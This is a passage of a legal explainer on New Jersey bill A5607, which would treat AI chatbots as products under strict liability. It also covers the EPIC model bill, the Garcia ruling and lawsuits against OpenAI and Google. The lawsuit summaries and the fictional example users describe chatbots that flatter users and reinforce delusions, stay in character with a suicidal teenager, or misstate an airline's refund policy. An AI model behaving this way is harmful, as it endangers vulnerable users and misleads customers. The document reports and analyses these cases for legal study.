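# New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607: strict product liability and data rules for AI chatbots

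## What the bill would do and whom it would cover

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607 is a pending state bill on AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that answer users in ordinary language. It would make a chatbot a product in liability law, so that an injured user could sue the company behind it much as they could sue the maker of a faulty appliance. It would also restrict what companies do with chat logs, the records of what users give a chatbot and what it answers. According to the official statement on the bill, which Pizarro (2026) reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill*, companies could not sell these logs or, as a rule, keep them for longer than two years, and they would have to assess their chatbots every month for risks of harm to users. Each violation would carry a $5,000 penalty, and users could bring some lawsuits themselves. The bill reached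 the Assembly, the lower house of the state legislature, on October 5, 2026, and one committee approved it two weeks later. On November 17 it was still waiting in a second committee, as Giella (2026) reported in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*.

A5607 would stop defendants in New Jersey from arguing that a chatbot is a service rather than a product. AI companies generally describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools, Giella notes. Product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries their products cause, developed around physical goods, so a defendant who persuades a judge that it sold a service may escape that law altogether. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists the product-versus-service distinction among the arguments that have let defendants get out of lawsuits. A similar bill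 from US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, the AI LEAD Act, would create a federal product liability claim against developers of AI systems, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

### The legal terms, with a charger that catches fire

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote the template for A5607 with two other advocacy organizations. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* argues that companies should answer for harmful chatbots "just like a charger that starts a fire".

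Suppose a phone charger overheats and burns its owner's hand. She would ordinarily seek compensation by claiming negligence, which is carelessness that causes harm. She has to show that the manufacturer owed her reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, for example by skipping a heat test, and that this failure caused the burn. Most of the argument is about the manufacturer's conduct, so if the company ran every test that a sensible company would run and the charger still overheated, she loses.

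Under strict liability, the owner does not have to prove that anybody was careless, and the manufacturer cannot win by proving that it was careful. But she ordinarily has to prove a defect, meaning a flaw in the product's manufacture, design or warnings that makes it unsafe. A loose joint in her particular charger would be a manufacturing defect. If every charger of that model lacks a part to cut the current when it overheats, the flaw is in the design. A charger that is safe on a table but dangerous under a pillow may be defective because nobody warned buyers of that danger. She also has to prove that the defect caused the burn, so a loose joint in the charger does not help her if the fire started in the lamp.

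In practice, strict liability and negligence claims differ less than the word "strict" suggests. In design cases, courts often ask whether a safer, workable alternative existed, which can be much like asking whether the company behaved reasonably. This overlap matters for chatbots because most complaints about them would concern design or warnings rather than manufacturing defects, which are flaws in individual units. A user harmed by a chatbot has usually been talking to the same model as everyone else.

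The clause that Giella quotes from A5607 would require providers to ensure that a chatbot's use "does not cause injury to a user". This is strict liability, meaning that providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. On its face, the clause goes further than the rule for the charger, because the duty depends on injury and the quoted words do not mention a defect. However, the official statement also classes a chatbot as a product "for the purposes of a product liability action", and a plaintiff in such an action normally has to prove a defect. Much of the bill's practical force depends on how a court would reconcile this requirement with the quoted clause.

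The remaining terms concern what happens when a company breaks a specific rule, even if nothing catches fire. If a statute requires every charger to carry a label with its safe temperature and a manufacturer leaves the label off, a civil penalty is money the manufacturer pays to the state, not to the charger's owner. Some statutes provide only for civil penalties and leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer. Others also give the people harmed a private right to sue, which lets the owner take the manufacturer to court herself for breaking the label rule.

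She may have only a small loss to sue over. If the unlabeled charger ruined a $40 lamp, few lawyers would take the case. The usual remedy is statutory damages, a sum fixed in advance by law that a successful plaintiff may receive without proving a loss of that size. If the law set statutory damages at $500, she could collect that amount for the lamp.

A5607 contains all of these devices. The state could collect $5,000 per violation, and a user harmed by a breach of certain provisions could sue for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The bill would therefore create two separate grounds for suing. Someone injured by a chatbot would rely mainly on the product clause. The rule against selling chat logs would cover a person whose provider sold one, even though that person may have no injury in the ordinary sense.

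### Which chatbots and which businesses

The official statement places nearly every duty on a "chatbot provider" but defines neither that term nor "chatbot". According to Giella, the bill would cover customer service, productivity and other general-purpose chatbots, and would apply to both the developers of chatbots and businesses that distribute them or otherwise make them available.

A5607 covers a wider range of chatbots than California's SB 243 and New York's AI Companion Models Law, which focus on companion chatbots. Companies build these for a social or emotional relationship with the user. EPIC and its partners write that they designed their model bill, the template for A5607, to cover all chatbots and to protect adults as well as children, because recent lawsuits involve both.

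The limits of the term "chatbot" are less clear. A phone menu that plays recorded answers is presumably outside the bill and an assistant that holds a conversation is inside it, but much software falls between the two. Examples include a search page that writes a paragraph above its links, a video game character with unscripted lines, and a word processor that redrafts a sentence on request. Giella's categories do not settle any of these cases, and a company with such a feature would need to read the bill's wording closely.

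Four businesses show how broadly the word "provider" might apply. The clearest case is a lab that trains its own model and offers it to the public as a general-purpose assistant. It creates the chatbot, distributes it and holds the logs, and Giella names Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as products the bill would cover. In a 2025 Rutgers University study that Giella cites, 57 percent of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once.

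A companion app is also clearly covered, because its maker makes a chatbot available to users, whatever the conversations are about. If the maker rents its model from a lab, it is less clear whether the lab has also made a chatbot available or has only supplied a component, like a firm that sells circuit boards to a charger manufacturer. Giella reports that providers could be liable even if they did not directly distribute the chatbot to the user, which suggests that the drafters had companies further up the supply chain in mind. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill with a closely similar clause, would explicitly make a provider liable even if it has no contract with the user. But a rule of this kind applies to the lab only if the lab counts as a provider, so it cannot by itself show that the lab is one.

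An airline that uses another firm's model to run a help desk on its website appears to be covered too, because Giella's description includes customer service chatbots and the businesses that make chatbots available. Ross Barnes, the founder of a British AI consulting firm, described this sort of situation to Giella in defense of the product approach. He argued that a customer who gets bad advice cares about who is responsible, not whether a person or a model gave it.

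According to the official statement, a provider must publish certain information about its chatbot, let users download their logs at any time, maintain a data security program and carry out monthly assessments. These duties may surprise an airline that bought its help desk from a vendor, and it may not know how to do the assessments. If the model's developer is also a provider, both companies owe every duty, and the statement has no rule for dividing the work. They would presumably divide it by contract, with the airline asking the developer to do the assessments and cover the cost of any lawsuit.

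The shop that resells a chatbot subscription is the least clearly covered of the four. If it sells a card with a code for a year's access to another company's assistant, it distributes a chatbot in the everyday sense, and Giella's list includes distributors. But the shop never sees a chat log and cannot change or test the model, so most of the data rules would have no practical effect on it. If it counts as a provider, it would still be liable for injuries under the liability clause, however careful it had been.

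Product law in many states is more lenient toward sellers who only passed a product along. Chambers describes this "innocent-seller dismissal" as another way defendants have left cases early, and expects such dismissals to become harder to get. It is uncertain whether they would still be available under A5607. The answer would matter to app stores, which distribute chatbots on a large scale.

Pizarro reported that the bill's geographic scope was still in question when the committee advanced it. The central case is surely a New Jersey resident who uses a Californian company's assistant at home, and EPIC presents the bill as a way for "New Jerseyans harmed by chatbots" to hold companies to account. It is less clear whether the bill would cover a commuter from Philadelphia who uses the same assistant at a desk in Camden, or a New Jersey student at college in Ohio.

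The official statement gives no effective date and lists no exemptions for small companies, free tools or particular industries. Some individual rules do have exceptions. For instance, a provider could keep a log for more than two years if another law required it. After enactment, the attorney general would write the rules on how providers must reduce the risks they find.

### Three example users

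The effects of a liability rule are easier to judge in specific cases. The three people here are fictional New Jersey residents.

An adult uses a lab's general-purpose assistant for office work, then begins asking it late at night about his suspicion that strangers are sending him coded messages. The replies treat the suspicion as reasonable and help him find more messages. Over several weeks he stops sleeping and stops going to work. His sister takes him to a hospital, where doctors treat him for a delusion and keep him for ten days.

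A 15-year-old girl spends hours a day on a companion app, talking with a character whose messages express affection for her. She writes about feeling worthless and wanting to hurt herself. The replies stay in character, and nothing in the app directs her to help. After a long exchange one evening, she harms herself and needs medical treatment.

A customer asks the service bot on an airline's website whether she can buy a full-fare ticket now and claim the money back later because of a death in the family. The bot, which runs on another company's model, says she can. The airline's policy doesn't allow this refund, and she loses $600. She suffers no physical or psychological harm.

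## Garcia v. Character Technologies: are chatbots already products in court?

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the maker of a companion app over her son's death under product liability law. The ruling covers complaints about the app's design but not about the ideas in its messages. It came early in a case that later settled, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Other judges may follow the ruling but are not required to.

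### The allegations

The plaintiff was Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to treat her factual allegations as true at that stage, so its summary of the facts is her account rather than the court's findings.

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk with chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational language model. Google refused to let them release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left that November to start their own company. Their app was rated for children 12 and over until August 2024.

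Sewell started using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. They returned his declarations of love, and some of the conversations were sexual. Garcia says he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters, and died soon afterward.

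Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. She brought product liability claims, including one for failure to warn. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. She also claimed negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

### Water heaters, video games and apps

The defendants argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not apply to it. Florida follows the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. It applies strict liability to products but does not define the word, giving only examples such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The next edition adds that intangible things like electricity can count as products if people distribute and use them in much the same way as physical goods.

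Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. In one case the Florida court cited, a mother argued that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. The judge held that the harm came from the game's expressive content, which was not a product. Judges have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims about particular functions of several platforms to proceed.

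Garcia's best Florida precedent involved the ride-hailing company Lyft. A person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver, and in 2022 a state trial court held that the app was a product for the purposes of that claim. The alleged defect was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida took the same approach in Garcia, holding that Character.AI was a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within the app.

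Chambers treats this as extending the reasoning in the federal social media cases to standalone AI systems. But the Florida support is fairly thin. Besides the Lyft decision, the court relied on a recommendation in a case against the dating app Grindr, and that case ended before the presiding judge had adopted the recommendation.

### Where the design ends and the ideas begin

Garcia's complaint objected to content, specifically the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. It also alleged that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. The court classed the latter allegations as being about design choices. It accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but reasoned that they were possible only because of the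 alleged design defects.

This last step is hard to apply to other cases. Every chatbot message depends on how the company built the chatbot, so on a broad reading almost any complaint about output would become a complaint about design. On a narrow reading, a plaintiff could sue over the missing age check but not over the messages that caused the harm. A judge can assess an age check without reading any conversations. The stuttering is harder to classify because the company designed it, but it reaches the user as words.

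Google has emphasized this difficulty in a later case, brought by the family of Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide after using its Gemini chatbot. The suit appears to be the first wrongful death case over Gemini, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the allegations about design are really about what the chatbot wrote, as MLex reported in *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google also argues that a chatbot's changing output is not a suitable subject for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

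Garcia would help the 15-year-old in the example most, because her case closely resembles Sewell's. Her lawyers could point out that the chatbot never referred her to help and that its character was built to act like someone who loved her. The hospitalized adult would have to argue that the lab trained its assistant to agree with users too readily. The lab would reply, as Google does, that he is complaining about the content of the answers. The airline customer would probably lose under this reasoning, because she is complaining about one false statement of the refund policy.

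### The argument that the output was speech

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, barred every claim. They relied on the users' right to receive speech, not on any right belonging to the chatbot. The court let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had once allowed to argue for the rights of young male customers.

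But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and the judge was "not prepared" to hold that it was. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which receive protection. In the court's view, they never explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive. The judge also drew on a 2024 opinion about content moderation, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform's owners still make an expressive choice of their own if they let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

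The judge did not hold that chatbot output lacks free speech protection, and the defendants could have raised the point again later. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, still criticizes the court on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, for "only a cursory analysis" of the issue. The criticism has some merit, given how much depends on the answer, but the judge was also responding to weak arguments.

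### What an early ruling settles

A motion to dismiss tests whether a complaint would support a legal claim if the facts it alleges were true. The court dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, in part because the alleged conduct was directed at her son, Sewell, and she was not present. Her other claims could proceed, but she had not yet proved that the app was defective or that a defect caused his death.

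Evidence could also have changed the result for Google. The court let Garcia sue Google as a component maker because she alleged that it contributed technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating its models. This is relevant to a lab that rents its model to a companion app, though supplying the model might not be enough on its own. The court also allowed a claim that Google knowingly helped distribute a defective product, based partly on the company's own early research into the dangers of its models. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider any fixes made after 2021, which might show that Google thought the problem was solved.

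Some judges decide even less at this stage. In a tentative ruling in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), the California judge McLaughlin treated the claim that Uber's app was a product as a factual allegation, which the court had to accept for the time being. The plaintiffs would need evidence for it later. McLaughlin also quoted the California rule that a trial court's written ruling "has no precedential value". A federal trial court's ruling can persuade other judges but does not bind them either.

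Only an appeals court could have given the Garcia ruling more authority. But FIRE notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the product or speech questions. Their settlement was one of a group across four states that the newsletter scenarica described in *the warning label*.

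### Raine and the later lawsuits

The best-known case against OpenAI began three months after the Garcia ruling. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, claiming strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way. The Florida court in Garcia allowed this kind of claim about a chatbot's design to proceed.

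The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law journals. That test for a defect depends on customers' expectations, rather than on whether the company could have built a safer product.

In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI disputes the cause of the death. It says that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). A jury might accept this and still think the design unsafe, since a chatbot can recommend help many times and give harmful replies in between. But the parents would also have to show that those replies caused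 his death.

Three court orders from 2026 have moved chatbot cases forward without deciding whether a chatbot is a product:

- **California Superior Court, February 3.** Judge Stephen Murphy, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), coordinated Raine with other suits against OpenAI. The National Law Review counts twelve cases. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without enough testing of its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to flatter and agree with users. The name of the proceeding is only a label.
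- **US District Court for the Northern District of California, April 13.** In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss a federal suit in favor of a related state case. Both arose from the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had discussed his delusions with ChatGPT, and of his mother, whom he killed. The suits include strict liability claims, but the order concerned which court should hear the dispute, as the Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
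- **Delaware Superior Court, July 24.** Judge Meghan Adams let the activist Robby Starbuck sue Google for defamation over false statements by its Bard chatbot, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Starbuck's claim concerns the content of the output, and it does not require Bard to be a product.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate cases against OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In November the family of a 13-year-old girl sued Google over Gemini, alleging defective design and failure to warn, among other claims (EdTech Law Center, *Emma v. Google*, 2026). A Florida federal court may also have to revisit the speech question. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it and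 argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### What a New Jersey statute would settle

None of these rulings from Florida, California and Delaware binds a court in New Jersey. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state, has taken a narrow view of "product" in a case about another kind of software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother whose son was killed by a man released before trial blamed the algorithm that New Jersey used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants. The Third Circuit held that the algorithm was not a product under the state's law, because it was not distributed commercially and was neither tangible nor similar to a tangible good. A defendant would surely cite the opinion, although it is not binding precedent and a chatbot sold by subscription is easier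 to compare with ordinary goods.

A5607 would remove this argument by declaring chatbots to be products. An injured user in New Jersey could argue that a chatbot was unsafe without first persuading a judge that an app is a product. Courts would also have less need to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses, at least when deciding whether product law applies.

The change would matter less to plaintiffs who can prove carelessness, because a negligence claim can succeed whether or not a platform is a product. Garcia's negligence claim also survived, because the court found that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

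A state law cannot settle whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, suggests that this may be the ultimate issue. If the output is protected speech, most injury claims would probably fail, including those for negligence. The commentary treats causation as a separate question for each case, because many factors contribute to a suicide. If a jury accepted OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's history, his parents could lose even under a law that called ChatGPT a product.

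## The model bill that New Jersey copied

A5607 takes the clause that would classify chatbots as products, and most of its data rules, from EPIC's template, the People-First Chatbot Bill. EPIC and its two partners released the template in January 2026 and revised it in June. A5607 reached the Assembly four months after the revision, but it still follows the January wording in several places.

### The authors and their reasons

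Kara Williams of EPIC, Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America and Brendan Bouffard of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, wrote the model bill. They released it on January 22 with endorsements from more than 70 organizations, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The endorsers include unions of nurses and farmers, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Alliance for Secure AI and ParentsSOS, a group founded by parents who blame technology for their children's deaths. Few of the endorsers specialize in product liability, so their support is better evidence that concern about chatbots is widespread than that the bill is well drafted.

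The model bill reuses language from existing laws and bills where possible. It leaves some choices in brackets for each state, such as whether children need a parent's consent until they are 13 or 18. Industry groups had sued over other technology safety laws, so the bill was also written to survive constitutional challenges. One precaution is a severability clause, which would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

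The model bill defines a user as a person of any age and a chatbot as any automated system that generates information in a way that "simulates interpersonal interactions or conversation", whatever its subject or purpose. To justify these broad definitions, EPIC and its partners cite lawsuits from November 2025 that allege ChatGPT manipulated users emotionally and worsened their delusions. The argument is persuasive for general-purpose assistants. Adam Raine and Stein-Erik Soelberg both used ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not market mainly as a companion, so a law limited to companion apps might have missed both cases. The lawsuits give less support for covering an airline's help desk chatbot, because few people confide suicidal thoughts to one.

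Technology companies, by contrast, have tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026).

### The two versions and A5607

The table compares EPIC's January text and EPIC's June text with the official statement on A5607 that Pizarro reproduced.

| Provision | January 2026 | June 2026 | A5607 |
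|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time a provider may keep chat logs | 10 years | 5 years | Changed: 2 years |
| Profiling limits | Personality and behavior | Emotional characteristics and vulnerabilities | Follows January |
| Risk assessment | Monthly, for risks of harm to users | No fixed interval; covers death, suicide attempts, psychiatric emergencies, emotional dependence and compulsive use | Follows January |
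| Duty to reduce the risks found | For all users, under state rules | Replaced by design limits for minors | Follows January |
| Publication of safety information | Monthly | At least quarterly, about the risk assessment | Keeps a duty to publish; interval not mentioned |
| Design limits for minors | None | Provider must disable features that create an unreasonable risk of the listed harms | Not mentioned |
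| Government access to chat logs | Only with a wiretap warrant | Same | Not mentioned |
| Punitive damages (extra money to punish the defendant) | For reckless and knowing violations | Same | Not mentioned |
| Who may enforce | Attorney general, district attorneys, municipalities and injured users | Same | Attorney general and harmed users; others not mentioned |

The official statement is only a summary, so A5607 may contain provisions that the table marks as "not mentioned". For example, Giella reports that the bill would stop providers from presenting a chatbot's output as professional advice. Both versions of the model bill have this rule, but the statement does not mention it.

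The duty to reduce risks is the clearest sign that A5607 is based on the model bill's January text, because the June version omits that duty. The limit on using profiles also matches the January text almost word for word, including the phrase "personality or behavioral characteristics". The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* (2026) says only that supporters describe A5607 as based on the model, but wording this close leaves little doubt. The official statement does not explain why the bill uses the older text. Williams still testified for A5607 in committee, as EPIC reported, and the Consumer Federation of America recommended that the committee pass it.

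The January wording would protect the hospitalized adult better. Under the June version, the lab would have to assess its assistant for the risk of psychiatric emergencies, but the safety rules would require design changes only to protect minors. A5607 would make the lab reduce risks to adults too, as far as the attorney general's rules required.

The 15-year-old might do better under the June version. If the companion app's maker knew or should have known that she was under 18, it would have to disable any feature that created an unreasonable risk of a suicide attempt or emotional dependence. A character that professes love for her could well be such a feature. New Jersey's attorney general might be able to write a similar rule under the duty to reduce risks, but the statement does not guarantee one.

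The June version's list of harms does not cover the airline customer's $600 loss. Under the January wording, the attorney general could decide that "risks of harm to users" include financial ones.

The profiling rules also cover different behavior. The June rule clearly applies to a companion app that labels a user as lonely, because that classifies an emotional characteristic. The January rule better fits a shopping assistant that labels someone an impulsive buyer. Both versions let providers analyze chat logs for user safety, so an app could still look for signs that a user is suicidal.

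New Jersey's two-year limit on keeping chat logs matches neither version. The model bill does not bracket this number for states to choose, so New Jersey's drafters changed a fixed term. They also appear to have narrowed the duty in the liability clause. Under the model bill, a provider must ensure that the use of its chatbot "does not cause injury", whoever is hurt. The A5607 clause that Giella quotes adds "to a user". This could matter in a case like that of Soelberg's mother, whom a ChatGPT user killed. But the model's next sentence makes providers liable for injuries to users, so her family might not have a strict liability claim under the model either.

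### Other states

Legislators had introduced the model bill in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont by July 10, 2026, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Celebrates House Introduction of the People-First Chatbot Act* (2026). The announcement does not describe the bills' progress. It also mentions no enactment, which the organization would surely have included.

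Vermont was first. Representative Monique Priestley had already introduced a version there when the authors released the model in January.

The Illinois bill, HB5044, takes only the liability section from the model bill, as EPIC (2026) noted when Williams testified for the bill in May. The House had already sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 27 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*), the usual step in Illinois when a bill misses a deadline. The May hearing shows that legislators were still considering it.

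These bills are a small share of state chatbot legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026 and describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. Ross Barnes, the consultant who defended A5607's product approach, told Giella that companies would "build to the strictest standard rather than run fifty versions". If he is right, one state could influence practice across the country; for instance, a provider might delete everyone's logs after two years because New Jersey required it. That is plausible for a data rule, which a company can apply to all its users at once. The effect on liability is less clear, because a stricter New Jersey law would not by itself let someone injured in Ohio sue under it.

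### The federal People-First Chatbot Act

Representatives Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas introduced a federal version on July 9, 2026. Its endorsers include the American Federation of Teachers, a labor union, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

Foushee's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), combines the two versions of the model. The five-year limit on chat logs, the list of harms and the design limits for minors come from the June version. The monthly risk assessments and the limit on using profiles of personality or behavior come from the January version. The bill also has rules that are in neither version. Users could have their logs and personal data deleted on request. A business that used a chatbot for customer service would have to say so at the start and, if the customer asked, transfer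 them immediately to a human in the United States.

This last rule seems to fit the case of the airline customer, who could have used it to ask a person about the refund. But the federal definition of a chatbot is narrower than the model bill's. It excludes software that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The customer service rule uses the same definition, so it might not cover a bot that could discuss only flights and refunds. That would depend largely on how firmly the airline had restricted the bot's underlying model.

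The federal bill keeps strict liability but drops the sentence that makes chatbots products. A user who suffered an "injury in fact" could recover actual damages. The text does not mention a defect, so the user would apparently have to prove only the injury and its cause. A5607 leaves unclear whether the user must also prove a defect. EPIC (2026) still described chatbots as "products, not people" in its announcement, but the federal bill would leave it to state law whether they are products.

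The bill would let the Federal Trade Commission (the national consumer protection agency), state officials and injured people enforce it. States would have to notify the commission before suing, if feasible, and could not sue a company over a violation while a federal case about it was pending.

The model bill sets much larger sums than New Jersey's $5,000. An injured person could receive up to $10,000 for each violation of the data rules. If a provider failed to disable a dangerous feature for a minor and this led to death, a suicide attempt or a psychiatric emergency that needed urgent treatment, the minimum would be $250,000 on top of actual damages. The 15-year-old could claim that amount if a court treated her self-harm as one of these events. A judge could increase an award up to fivefold for willful or knowing violations.

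The federal bill would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well. New Jersey could therefore keep its shorter limit on chat logs if both bills passed. Foushee and Casar are Democrats in a House with a Republican majority, and their bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

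## How the strict liability clause would change New Jersey law

Under New Jersey's Product Liability Act of 1987, a manufacturer can be liable for an injury without having been careless, but the injured person has to prove that the product was defective. A5607 might add chatbots to the products that the Act covers, or it might make providers pay for any injury that the use of a chatbot causes, even if the chatbot was not defective. The first reading seems more likely, though the bill's wording gives some support to each.

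### What a plaintiff has to prove now

The Act governs any claim "for harm caused by a product", whatever legal theory the plaintiff relies on, except claims that a seller broke an express warranty (a specific promise about the product). *Section 2A:58C-1* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2024), which sets this scope, does not define "product", so the Third Circuit had to find its own definition in *Rodgers v. Christie*. A5607 would fill that gap for chatbots.

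Under *Section 2A:58C-2* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2024), a manufacturer or seller is liable "only if" the plaintiff proves that a defect in manufacture, warnings or design kept the product from being reasonably safe or suitable for its intended use. The plaintiff must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the manufacturer's own specifications or performance standards, or from otherwise identical units. Such claims rarely suit chatbots, but if a company has published rules on how its chatbot should answer suicidal users, a plaintiff could argue that those rules are "performance standards" and that a chatbot that breaks them is defective. Warning claims are more straightforward. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not adequately warn users of a danger as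 specific as reinforcing a delusion.

The Act defines harm fairly broadly, covering physical illness, injury and death, damage to property other than the product itself, and "pain and suffering, mental anguish or emotional harm". It also covers losses that follow from any of these, such as a spouse's loss of companionship, but not purely financial loss.

Product status would also limit the claims plaintiffs can bring. The Act replaces the older claims for negligence and implied warranty with a single claim based on a defect, according to the New Jersey chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), written by the defense firm Schenck, Price, Smith & King. The National Law Review's *Product Liability Claims in New Jersey* cites a state appeals court to include misrepresentation and consumer fraud among the replaced claims. In Florida, Garcia could sue for both negligence and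 product liability. A New Jersey plaintiff who can now argue that a chatbot is a service provided carelessly might have to prove a defect instead if A5607 becomes law.

This exclusivity has limits. In the litigation over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, a federal court held that the Act did not replace negligence and fraud claims against a trade association, because they concerned its alleged misrepresentations about risks rather than the sale of a defective product. A negligence claim might also survive under EPIC's model bill, which preserves every "right, claim, remedy, presumption, or defense" in existing law, but the official statement on A5607 does not mention such a provision.

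### How courts judge a design

New Jersey courts judge a product's design by a risk-utility test. They weigh how likely and how serious the danger is against how useful the product is, and ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced the danger at a reasonable cost without impairing the product's usefulness. A plaintiff usually shows this by proposing a safer design. In *Vicente v. DePuy Synthes* (2021), a patient sued over metal plates and screws surgeons had used to repair his injuries. A federal court dismissed his design claim because he had neither identified a reasonable alternative design nor compared the product's risks with its benefits, Chambers reports.

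The hospitalized adult could propose an assistant that questions implausible beliefs, or that stops helping a user collect evidence for them. The lab would reply that this assistant would be worse at ordinary work. For example, it might lecture a novelist about paranoia when asked for help with a plot about coded messages. A jury would have to decide whether the lab could have protected the adult without making the assistant much less useful.

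The lab would also have two defenses that apply only to design claims. Under one, it would win if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product "left the control of the manufacturer", under *§ 2A:58C-3* of the New Jersey Statutes (2026). That moment is easy to identify for a charger but not for a hosted chatbot, which never really leaves the lab's control and which the lab can change on any day. UIC Law Library makes the related point that AI systems can change after release and so have no fixed design. If a court used the date of the harmful conversation, the lab would have to justify not using safeguards invented since launch, which would help plaintiffs considerably.

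Under the other defense, the manufacturer is not liable if the harm came from a danger that is inherent in the product and that an ordinary consumer would recognize. The defense does not apply if the manufacturer could feasibly have eliminated the danger without making the product less useful.

A 2025 appeals court decision, *Berkoski v. Honda*, shows how strong this defense can be. A Honda CR-V crossed the center line and struck another car, killing both drivers. The other driver's widower argued that the CR-V was defective because it lacked a lane departure warning and a lane-keeping system, both of which Honda already put in its more expensive models. The court ruled for Honda without a trial. It reasoned that ordinary drivers know a car leaves its lane if nobody steers it, and that the technology could not "feasibly eliminate" that danger because it only assists a driver who remains responsible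 for steering. The New Jersey Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

AI companies would surely cite *Berkoski*, because a detector for suicidal messages, like a lane departure warning, lowers a risk without eliminating it. But users know less about the risks of chatbots, which weakens the comparison. Everyone knows that a driver has to steer a car, and many people know that chatbots get facts wrong, but far fewer would expect a chatbot to encourage a delusion for several weeks.

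### Two readings of the clause

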